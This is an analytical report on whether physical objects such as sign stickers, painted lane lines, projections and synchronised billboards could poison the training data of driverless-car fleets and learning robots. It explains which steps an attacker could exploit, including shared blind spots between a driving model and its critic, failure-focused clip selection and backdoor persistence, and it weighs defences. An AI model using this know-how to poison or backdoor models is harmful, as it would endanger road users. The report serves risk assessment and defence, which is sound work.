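Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a company post from December 2025, describes a learning loop in which a model called the Critic first reviews logs of driverless trips and flags poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives to what the car did and uses them to train the Driver, its driving software. Waymo tests the new version in simulation, where the Critic checks that the fault is gone, and releases it only if a safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

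Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, also describes the labelling step. The Critic examines millions of road miles a week, and riders and local communities send feedback. Waymo extracts the recordings that seem relevant, uses "advanced auto-labelers" to categorise them, and retrains its models. Simulation and the safety review follow, as before.

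It isn't clear whether the automatic labellers mark individual signs in an image, for example as "stop", or only sort whole clips into groups such as "temporary signs". A mislabelled sign could teach a model to misread signs, while a wrongly sorted clip would mainly affect which clips engineers look at.

A model that learns from driving logs may copy what a fooled car did, and generating better driving to train on avoids this danger. If a projected pedestrian made a car brake on an empty road, the Critic could flag the stop and Waymo could train on a smoother drive past the same spot. But the Critic probably won't flag the stop if it also mistakes the projection for a person.

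Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless cars have now logged far more miles than those recordings cover. A driverless taxi has no safety driver whose interventions would reveal mistakes, so the Critic has to find more of them. Riders can complain, but they may not notice when the car misses a sign on a quiet street.

### One foundation model behind the Driver and its Critic

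The Driver, the Critic and the Simulator all derive from one model, the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo adapts it into large "teacher" models for each of the three jobs, then trains smaller "student" models to imitate them, because the teachers are too big to run in a car or to process hundreds of millions of miles of driving. A student Driver controls the car, and a student Critic processes the logs. The teacher Critics also help to build evaluation datasets automatically.

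This shared origin could give the Driver and the Critic some of the same weaknesses. If both misclassify an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign, the car drives through the junction without stopping, the Critic rates it as within the limit, and nobody flags the trip. A test set built with the Critic's help could contain the same error.

The shared error might also keep the recording out of the training data, since a flag from the Critic is one of the main ways recordings are selected. Without a flag, the recording would have to be selected for another reason, such as a rider complaining about the same junction.

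Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". The Critic has some advantages over the Driver, because Waymo trains it for a different task and it can presumably use what happened later in the log. Waymo hasn't disclosed how often the two make the same mistake, which is the figure outsiders most need.

Poisoned data could in principle reach the foundation model, because Waymo fine-tunes one part of it, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, on its own driving data. The poison could then affect all three models derived from it. Adapting the foundation model to each job might weaken a backdoor, but in the experiments on lane detectors and robots, further training on clean data usually left much of the backdoor in place.

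Waymo's cars combine cameras, lidar and radar. Lidar should reveal that a projected image of a pedestrian is not a real person, but it would help less with attacks on signs, because Waymo says its cars use cameras to read street signs and detect the colours of traffic lights.

The software can check the camera's reading of a permanent sign against a stored map. If the map has a stop sign at a junction and the camera reports a speed limit sign, the software at least has a conflict to resolve. The map can't provide this check for a temporary stop sign, which Waymo gives as an example of what the car must handle as it drives. Waymo also updates its maps continuously with an automated system, so if enough cars misread a sign, the error might end up in the map too.

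The cars also have a separate validation layer, which checks every path the Driver proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws. It can block a path that risks a collision. Waymo doesn't explain where this layer gets its information about signs, so it's unclear whether it would catch a misread stop sign.

This layer protects the car on the road but doesn't check the training data. If it rejects a bad path, the log may still contain the model's wrong proposal, as with the simulated agents whose GPS rule overrode a fooled model's output.

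### Thirty-second clips from Tesla owners

Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* describes two kinds of camera recording, each at most 30 seconds long, that a customer's car may send to the company. The car automatically captures a "Safety Event" recording after a serious event such as a collision, and Tesla links it to the car's identification number. "Fleet Learning" recordings help the software learn to recognise lane lines, street signs and traffic light positions. The owner must consent to Fleet Learning recordings and can withdraw consent on the car's touchscreen.

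Tesla also says it doesn't record continuously. Footage from the dashcam and Sentry Mode, which monitors a parked car for threats, stays with the owner. A car that passes an altered sign therefore may not send Tesla a picture of it.

Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* states that a clip "may be several MBs" and that the cars collect clips only in "limited scenarios". Assuming a file size of 5 megabytes and 30 frames a second, a 30-second clip has about 5.6 kilobytes per frame, while an uncompressed colour image of just 224 × 224 pixels takes about 150 kilobytes. Compression this strong would preserve bold stickers much better than delicate patterns.

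The consent rule reduces the number of cars that can upload a recorded attack, though Tesla doesn't say what share of owners agree. An attacker could still consent and use their own car, but they would have to get it to record the attack, and Tesla decides which scenarios trigger a recording.

Tesla says Fleet Learning clips remain anonymous and that it doesn't link them to the owner or the car. This protects privacy but could make an attack harder to investigate. If one car sent 50 clips of an altered sign, engineers might not be able to tell them from clips sent by 50 different cars. Other details, such as the weather or the position of parked vehicles, might still reveal that the clips came from one car.

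Tesla has also collected training data with its own test cars. Its *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023) describes clearly marked cars with sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar, which send their recordings to the company's servers. Tesla used these recordings to develop and train its driver-assistance software, and said it didn't share them with outside service providers. That policy would have kept the recordings from a dishonest labelling company, the attacker in the lane-detection experiment with traffic cones. The notice is almost four years old, and Tesla may have changed its practice since.

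In its accounts of these recordings, Tesla doesn't say whether people or models label them, how it chooses clips for training, or what tests a new model has to pass. Abbaspour and colleagues write that Tesla's data engine had "ingested" over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026, but Tesla doesn't confirm this in its own disclosures.

The 9 billion miles probably describes how far customers have driven with the software on, not how much video Tesla has. At 30 mph, a car covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so 9 billion miles of video would require 36 billion 30-second clips. That seems inconsistent with collection in "limited scenarios". An estimate based on the 9 billion miles could therefore greatly overstate how diluted a poisoned clip would be.

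### Robots that learn from their own attempts

The Chinese robot maker AgiBot took part in two studies in 2026 that retrained a shared model on the experience of many robots. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 16 two-armed robots to restock shelves, brew tea, mix cocktails and pack shoes. The robots uploaded complete recordings of their attempts, and a central computer retrained the model and sent them the updated version every 50 training steps. Each experiment lasted four hours and produced about 60 hours of data. The model's average score across the study's eight tasks reached 95%.

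Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The people who supervised the robots presumably decided which attempts had succeeded. They could also take over, and the system stored their corrections in the same way as the robot's own movements. A second model learned from the outcomes which actions tend to lead to success, so failed attempts were useful too.

While the robots were working, the system updated only the part of the shared model that produces movements, not the part that processes images and language. A misleading object in the new recordings could therefore change how the robots move without changing how the model processes images. Updates also went out so often that there was little time for a safety review like Waymo's.

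The second study, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI, used up to 96 robots. It started with a model that people had already trained with demonstrations and corrections. After that, operators only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. The model copied recorded actions only from successful attempts. On a phone-packaging task, its success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

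Failures still influenced training. When an attempt failed, the software took up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end and searched the successful attempts for similar stretches. It typically picked the ten closest matches and trained on them more often.

Each success label covers a whole attempt, which in phone packaging means about 3,500 recorded time steps. If a strange object made a robot squeeze a phone too hard, but the phone was still packed correctly, the operator would probably mark the attempt a success. The model would then learn the hard squeeze as a good example. The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in one day, so operators could hardly have reviewed each movement.

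If an object caused many failures, the software would concentrate on successful attempts in similar scenes. That could well make the model more resistant, because the actions in those attempts worked. But the software uses a frozen copy of the model's own vision component to compare scenes, so an object that confuses the robot might also disrupt the search. The search also compares the robot's joint positions, which a pattern on an object can't alter directly.

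The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses a model to judge individual actions. As Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe, each attempt gets an outcome label, and experts sometimes step in to correct the robot. A second model, the value function, learns from these outcomes to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete. The score for a series of actions is then, in simplified form:

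score = predicted steps left before − steps taken − predicted steps left after

In an invented example, a robot is about to pick up a shirt, and the value function predicts that the task will take 400 more steps. The robot takes 50 steps and drops the shirt, and the prediction rises to 420. The score is 400 − 50 − 420 = −70, which marks the actions as poor. If a pattern on the shirt led the value function to predict 300 steps instead of 420, the score would be +50, and the same mistake would be scored as good progress.

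The robot's model trains on all these actions, each tagged as an improvement or not. The value function assigns the tags, though people supply the outcome. The value function starts from a separate, smaller pretrained model, which may make it less likely to share the robot model's mistakes. Nobody seems to have tested it on scenes altered to fool the robot.

Physical Intelligence also trains on recordings from businesses that use its models. One partner, Weave, runs laundry-folding robots, including one in a San Francisco laundromat. Physical Intelligence (2026) reports that adding Weave's data to the first stage of training cut missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50%. Another partner, Ultra, packs online orders in warehouses. Its remote staff step in when the model fails, and their corrective movements become labels in the training data for the next version.

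Unlike at a research site, customers bring the clothes to the laundromat, so members of the public choose many of the objects in front of the robot's cameras. Someone could get a printed pattern into a recording by handing in a shirt, but the pattern would poison a model only if it affected the labels or became a spurious cue.

### The search for a real incident

To document a case of fleet data poisoning through a physical object, someone would have to show that the altered object was recorded in a fleet's training data and that a later model behaved differently because of the recording. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 returned eight passages on related attacks, and none reported such a case. The search did not cover incident databases, regulators' records or news reports, which might describe one.

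The research literature treats poisoning as a possibility. Gupta and Passerone's survey, for example, lists adversarial examples in the training set and interception of data while a company collects it among the ways to poison a vehicle's vision system, but gives no real case of either.

Patterns designed to confuse detectors exist outside laboratories. In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen and the media company Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one and drove it past a Flock surveillance camera, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). Swearingen says the pattern was effective, but the test did not involve a driving model.

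### What outsiders cannot observe

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened, because companies keep most of the relevant information private. Public documents supply only parts of what the earlier estimate of harm requires:

| Step | What companies have made public | What an outsider would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Tesla's consent rule and 30-second limit; complete attempts from AgiBot's robots | The share of passes by an altered object that reach the company |
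| Selection | Waymo's Critic and rider feedback; the search for similar successes in the 96-robot study | How often the selection picks altered scenes |
| Labelling | Waymo's automatic labellers; outcome labels and corrections for robots | The error rate on altered scenes |
| Retraining | The general method | The number of similar clips and how much weight they get |
| Release | Waymo's simulation tests and safety review | Whether the tests include the altered scene with a correct label |

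Having a car's own data wouldn't solve this. Tesla owners can request their cars' data and share it, but Tesla forbids recipients to benchmark or reverse engineer Tesla's features, or to build datasets or models beyond the agreed purpose. A clip from one car also can't show what Tesla did with that clip.

Proving that a recording changed a model is difficult even for the company. The most direct test is to train the model again without the suspect clips and see whether the fault disappears. Two training runs can differ by chance, so engineers might need several runs with the clips and several without, which is expensive for a large model. They would also need the original data. Tesla says it keeps data only as long as necessary, so the clips might be gone by the time anyone suspected them.

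Known cases of poisoning, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, were easier to notice than the poisoning of a driving model would be. The model might change months after a car filmed a sign with a sticker on it, in an update that also changed many other things. A driver who saw a new error would have no particular reason to connect it with a sticker on another street.

A short calculation shows how little a failed search can establish when incidents are hard to detect. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that an incident has happened, and let *d* be the probability that the search would find it if it had. If the search finds nothing, and false reports are impossible, then:

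*P*(an incident happened) = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability that a real incident has occurred, and a search then finds none. The probability falls to 9.5% if the search had a 5% chance of finding a real incident, and to 1.1% if it had a 90% chance. These numbers are invented, but a search limited to recent preprints is surely closer to the first case, since an operator that found a poisoned model would have little reason to publish a paper about it.

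The chance of detecting poisoning depends on how often it affects a vehicle's behavior. A model that began to ignore ordinary stop signs would soon cause crashes or at least complaints, and the fault would probably become public even if the cause didn't. A backdoor activated only by a particular sticker could go unnoticed for much longer.

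## Which physical attacks could persist after upload

Stickers on signs, altered lane lines and patterns that distort depth estimates could keep causing errors after someone removes them from the street, but only if software copies the car's mistake into the training labels. A scene cue that accompanies correct labels, such as a billboard synchronised with a traffic light, could persist without a labelling error. This is the only one of these attacks that researchers have traced from an altered scene to a damaged model, and they did so in a simulator. Projections, sensor interference, misleading written signs and rearranged objects would probably do little lasting harm.

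Lopez Pellicer and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Morgulis and colleagues as their example of data poisoning. This appears to be the paper that tested printed signs on a commercial car. The test did not change the car's model, so it is evidence only about evasion.

### Verdicts on eight kinds of attack

In the table, a verdict is "demonstrated" if researchers trained a model on scenes of this kind and measured the result. It is "supported by analogy" if the evidence comes from edited files or another kind of model, and "conjectural" if it rests on reasoning alone. There seem to be no published error rates for people or software labelling these attacks in fleet data, so the two labelling columns contain estimates.

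| Attack | Fidelity of the recording | Likely error by a human labeller | Likely error by an automatic labeller | Recurrence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected phantoms | Faithful, but often only a few frames | Low if the person watches the whole clip | Moderate with cameras alone, low with lidar | Low, because someone has to run the device | The effect ends when the object is removed (conjectural) |
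| Sensor interference | Poor, because the sensor data is wrong | Low if the damage is obvious, but the scene may be unreadable | Moderate, lower if another sensor still works | Low, because someone has to run the device | The effect ends when the object is removed (conjectural) |
| Misleading written signs | Faithful | Low | High if the labelling model obeys the text, otherwise low | High while the sign is up | Correct labelling makes the recording useful for robustness (conjectural) |
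| Rearranged objects around robots | Faithful | Low for an obvious accident, higher for a small mistake | Moderate, because software may accept a harmful action as a success | Moderate, because similar arrangements occur by accident | Correct labelling makes the recording useful for robustness (demonstrated for a separate guard model) |
| Sign stickers | Faithful | Low | High if the sticker also fools the labelling model | High, possibly on many signs | The error could persist if automatic labels repeat it (supported by analogy) |
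| Altered lane markings | Faithful | Low to moderate | Moderate, low with an independent map | High until someone repaints the road | The error could persist if automatic labels repeat it (supported by analogy) |
| Depth-distorting patterns | Faithful images, false depth | High, because people can't measure depth by eye | High with the car's own stereo depth, low with lidar | High, because fences and stripes are common | The error could persist if automatic labels repeat it (conjectural) |
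| Scene cues tied to a correct label | Faithful | None, because the label is right | None, for the same reason | High while the attacker controls the cue | A false association could persist despite correct labels (demonstrated in simulation) |

Several of these verdicts depend on how the clips are labelled. If people labelled every clip, stickers and altered lane lines would move to the group that is useful for robustness. If a vision-language model labelled them, the written signs that Burbano and colleagues tested could move to the group whose errors persist.

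Interference with a sensor can keep it from recording an object that should be labelled. If flashing light hides a pedestrian in a dark frame, a labeller may mark the road as empty. Lidar data could show the pedestrian. Without that data, the operator would do better to discard the clip.

Some interference is easier for a labeller to spot in the recording than for a passer-by to spot on the street. In *TwinIR*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) attacked a vehicle's cameras with near-infrared light, which cameras record but people barely see.

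Depth labels usually have to come from a sensor or a model. If lidar supplies the label, a striped van becomes a useful example of a surface that stereo cameras misjudge. If the labelling software instead matches the two camera images the way the car does, it will probably store the same false distance.

The evidence on rearranged objects is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, correct labels helped a separate guard model detect the danger more than they helped the robot's policy avoid it.

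### A sticker on a stop sign

One sticker design may work on many signs. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes plain black or white stickers that, when placed in the same position on each sign, made a research classifier misread every sign tested. The tests used street-view pictures, and the classifier gave some wrong answers with up to 90% confidence. An attacker who put such stickers on signs across a city would introduce the same cue into recordings from many junctions. Selection software would be less likely to reject these recordings as duplicates than repeated clips of a single sign.

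The attack is most likely to fail at the labelling step. A person will usually recognise a stop sign with a sticker on it, because people and models rely on different features. Ma and colleagues tested this by generating false stop signs that each lacked one feature. When they left out the word "STOP", people recognised a stop sign in only 19% of the images, but the model detected one in 82%. A real stop sign still has the word on it, so a person should be unlikely to mislabel it.

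People sometimes mistake false signs for real ones. When Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether an image contained a real sign, 21% said yes for the team's false signs, compared with 90% for ordinary ones. If three people labelled each image independently and the majority decided, the error rate for false signs would fall to about 11%. It would fall less if most of the errors came from a few especially convincing images.

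If software labels the clips, the best check is a map made before the attack, such as the ones Waymo already keeps for its cars. A person can review any clip where the new label disagrees with the map.

Later frames help only if the sticker fails at some point during the approach, and the same is true of the sign memory in the cars that Wang and colleagues tested.

Recordings from another time of day can also expose an attack. Gupta and Passerone describe reflective patches that are hard to notice by day but affect sign recognition at night, when a car's headlights shine on them. A daytime clip of the same sign would contradict the night-time label.

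Filtering out suspicious images is less promising. Ma and colleagues tried three defences that detect adversarial patches, and the attack still succeeded 83%, 58% and 44% of the time. The defence that reduced it to 44% also cut the detection of ordinary signs to 4%. An offline filter could send flagged images to people instead of discarding them, but a filter that flags nearly every real sign wouldn't save them any work.

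### An altered lane line

A false lane line can produce bad labels if the labelling software draws the lane in the wrong place or the log stores the car's swerve as an example of good steering. Han and colleagues wrote the false annotations for their backdoor themselves, whereas an attacker who paints a line would need the labelling software to produce them.

Disturbing one road boundary may not be enough, because Hu and colleagues found that the model can often recover the road's shape from another boundary that is still visible. Their attack therefore uses two points of light. On the nuScenes dataset, it lowered a standard measure of map accuracy by only 3 to 9 percentage points but raised the share of unsafe planned paths by 19 to 20 points. An operator who looked only at average map accuracy could underestimate the danger.

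The false label is again the attack's weakest point, and comparing it with an independent map is the check most likely to expose it. If the lane had a different shape last month and the city hasn't reported any roadworks, the clip needs human review. If most human drivers ignore the new line and continue straight, their recorded routes will also disagree with the automatic label.

The map is a poor check on new labels if the same cars produced it with the same kind of model. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that models which draw maps while driving tend to predict symmetrical roads. A flashlight or a patch beside an asymmetrical road can exploit this bias. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024) warns that vehicles sending false data could trigger a false map update, which would reach other vehicles. The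 attacker there controls the vehicles, but a deceptive lane line might cause uncompromised vehicles to send the same false data. Operators would be safer comparing new labels with an older version of the map, or with one that surveyors made separately.

If a false label gets through, ordinary objects might later trigger the error. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) describes a backdoor triggered by mud spots of many different shapes. The researchers poisoned the dataset directly, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could poison the data from the road. But it suggests that an association with something as common as mud could affect cars long after the attacker has left.

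### A brief projection

A pedestrian projected for half a second appears in only a few frames of each passing car's log. To supply many recordings, the attacker has to keep a projector running or control a screen for weeks. The attack is therefore most likely to fail by producing too few recordings.

A second sensor such as lidar is the best check. A fleet with only cameras can use later frames, because a real pedestrian doesn't vanish in the middle of the road.

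Later frames could have the opposite effect on a world model, which learns by predicting what happens next. *BadDreamer* (2026) inserted an oncoming delivery rider into a few frames of a driving clip, four of 39 in one example, and left the rest unchanged. The later footage serves as the training target, so the model learns to predict that the rider will disappear.

A projection that switches off would create much the same sequence without editing. The later frames would reinforce the false lesson, since the projected person really is gone. It is hard to say how many such clips would lead a world model to predict that real pedestrians will vanish too. An operator could avoid the problem by excluding clips in which the camera and lidar disagree.

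### A synchronised billboard

Patel and colleagues repeated their billboard experiment with different, randomly chosen billboard locations, so the attack didn't depend on an unusually favourable junction. Neither human review of the labels nor a second sensor would stop it, and later frames would only repeat the association.

In a large fleet, the step most likely to fail is getting the model to rely on the billboard, because a production model should already read most traffic lights well.

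A map that shows the position of each traffic light can help the software crop the billboard out of the image. If a model takes in the whole scene, engineers need to test it by covering or swapping objects near the light and checking whether its output changes, which could reveal the false association before release.

Patel and colleagues report the poisoned classifier's accuracy only with billboards in view, so it isn't clear how well it would read the lights once the billboards were gone. The false association stays in the weights, but the attacker may have to put the billboards back to exploit it.

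### Whether a few clips disappear in a large dataset

The strongest objection is that a few altered clips can hardly matter among millions. Most training updates come from clean recordings, many of which contradict the error. An attacker with a sticker also can't add altered recordings nearly as easily as someone who can edit the dataset.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) offers a mathematical version of this argument. Suppose the most efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to get a particular case right, and the training set has *N* examples. The conjecture is that even the best defence can tolerate at most about

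*N* ÷ *n*

poisoned examples, up to a constant factor. If *P* of the *N* examples are poisoned, a random sample of *n* contains *nP* ÷ *N* of them on average. When *P* reaches *N* ÷ *n*, that average is one, so a sample just large enough to learn from will usually contain some poison.

If an ordinary stop sign takes 100 examples to learn, the limit in a dataset of a million clips would be about 10,000 poisoned clips. If an unusual temporary sign takes 100,000 examples, the limit would be about 10. These numbers are invented to illustrate why dilution should protect common cases better than difficult ones. The conjecture describes the best possible defence, so ordinary training may tolerate far fewer poisoned clips.

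Fleet operators don't choose their training clips at random. Waymo, for example, uses a model to flag poor driving, which may flag clips where a sticker causes a visible mistake. Suppose 60 clips in a pool of a million show an altered sign, and engineers choose 10,000 clips for the next round of training. A random choice would include 0.6 of the altered clips on average. Selection that favours failures might include all 60, raising their share from 0.006% to 0.6%. Mixing the selected clips back into a large archive would lower that share again.

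Experiments on active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people label, show how strong this effect can be. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, Müller and Böttinger (2021) altered 500 images so that a standard image-processing network represented them all almost identically. Because the images had different correct labels, the model training on them was highly uncertain and selected all 500, although clean images outnumbered them about eight to one. Random selection would have taken 12.6% of them. The model's accuracy fell from 86% to 34%.

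Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, started with a pool of images that the current model had misclassified, much as a fleet might collect its failures. They poisoned 0.5% of this pool and tuned the poisoned images to make the model uncertain. On CIFAR-10, one selection method chose 95.8% of the poisoned images, compared with 8.6% for random selection, and the backdoor's success rate rose from 16.4% to 48.2%. But a second kind of trigger usually remained weak even when all its poisoned images entered training.

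Both teams edited image files. Zhi and colleagues also needed the current model's weights, and their poisons lost their advantage over random selection when tuned on a different model. An attacker with a sticker and no access to the fleet's model would probably lose that advantage too.

A very effective sticker may also escape selection based on uncertainty. Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. It is about 0.38 for probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and about 0.86 for 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. Selection by entropy would therefore favour a sticker that partly works over one that produces a confident error. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) describes a defence that adds randomness to the selection, which makes it harder to exploit.

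Selecting rare failures can also improve the labels, which weakens the reply considerably. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) describes a Waymo method that sends rare objects to people for labelling and leaves the rest to an automatic labeller. On rare objects such as large vehicles, a detector trained entirely on human labels scored 60.18, while one trained largely on automatic labels scored 43.59. If software recognises a stickered sign as unusual, the same selection that overcomes dilution will probably also get the sign labelled correctly.

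The software may not rate a successful attack as rare. Jiang and colleagues measure rarity from a detector's internal representation of an object. If a sticker makes a stop sign's representation resemble that of a speed limit sign, the stop sign could be grouped with thousands of ordinary speed limit signs. The image would then go to the automatic labeller, which might make the same mistake. Their method was for 3D detection of objects such as vehicles, so this is speculation about how a similar system would treat signs.

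The number of poisoned examples may also matter more than their share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. A backdoor that made the models produce gibberish worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The poison was only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

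This result is a real problem for the claim that a large dataset is enough protection. But nothing in the clean documents trained the model to ignore the trigger phrase, and the attacker wrote both the phrase and the response to it. A stop sign with a sticker still has the shape, colour and text that are associated with "stop" in millions of other clips. The experiment is therefore better evidence that poisoning can create a backdoor with an unusual trigger than that it can cause an error that spreads to ordinary stop signs.

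Neither side has measured how many altered clips it takes to change a production driving model, or whether their number or their share of the dataset matters more. Outsiders also don't know how often fleets select these clips, or how often the selected ones are mislabelled. A useful experiment would vary the number of altered clips and the size of the dataset separately, using a real fleet's selection and labelling software.

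### Cleaning the street and repairing the model

Removing a sticker takes one visit to the street. It ends the evasion attack at that place and stops the supply of new recordings. If the fleet hasn't yet trained on the existing clips, engineers can delete or relabel them and leave the deployed model alone. After training, the repair becomes much larger:

| Remedy | What it achieves | What may remain |
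|---|---|---|
| Remove the object | Ends the attack there and prevents new recordings | Uploaded clips, trained models and copies of the object elsewhere |
| Find the recordings | Identifies the affected data | Clips the search missed, and synthetic scenes based on them |
| Delete or relabel the recordings | Protects later training | The error in models that have already trained on them |
| Retrain the model | Can remove the error from the next version | Some of the error, if training starts from the poisoned weights |
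| Replace the deployed model | Ends the error in vehicles that receive a clean version | The error in vehicles that haven't updated |

The search is easiest when someone reports a particular sign, because engineers can look for clips from that place and period. It is much harder when they know only that a new model behaves strangely. They also have to check anything made using the clips, such as automatic map updates.

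Relabelling is often better than deletion. A stickered stop sign labelled "stop" gives the next model a direct counterexample to the old error. For the billboard, engineers would need images in which the picture and the light don't match.

How much of a network to retrain depends on the attack. Müller and Böttinger found that retraining the whole network, including the part that processes images, cancelled the harm from their poisons. But Patel and colleagues found that retraining all the weights made their billboard attack stronger than retraining only the last layers did. The results probably differ because Müller and Böttinger's altered images depended on weaknesses in a fixed part of the network, while a billboard is a real feature that a more flexible network can learn to use. Patel's team was still training on the poisoned scenes, so their result isn't evidence against full retraining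 on clean data.

In Souly and colleagues' language model experiments, further training on clean data weakened backdoors slowly, and the speed depended on how the poison had entered training. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. An operator who tested this repair too early could therefore misjudge how well it would work.

Companies such as Waymo, which train small models to imitate large ones, have to repair both, because an error left in a large model could reappear in each new small one.

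For some small models, an operator can calculate the worst possible damage before deciding whether to retrain. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) does this for a network that predicts steering angles, whose last layers were fine-tuned on a video with difficult lighting. Given limits on how many steering labels are false and by how much, the method guarantees that the network's average error stays below a certain level. The guarantee weakens as more false labels are allowed, and it is very sensitive to the size of each label's error. It covers only the fine-tuning of those last layers, which is much less than retraining a whole production model.

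A new version then has to pass its safety tests and reach the vehicles. If the operator has kept a model from before the clips entered training, restoring it could end the error sooner. But the fleet would lose any improvements made since, and the old model would still be vulnerable to the original sticker.
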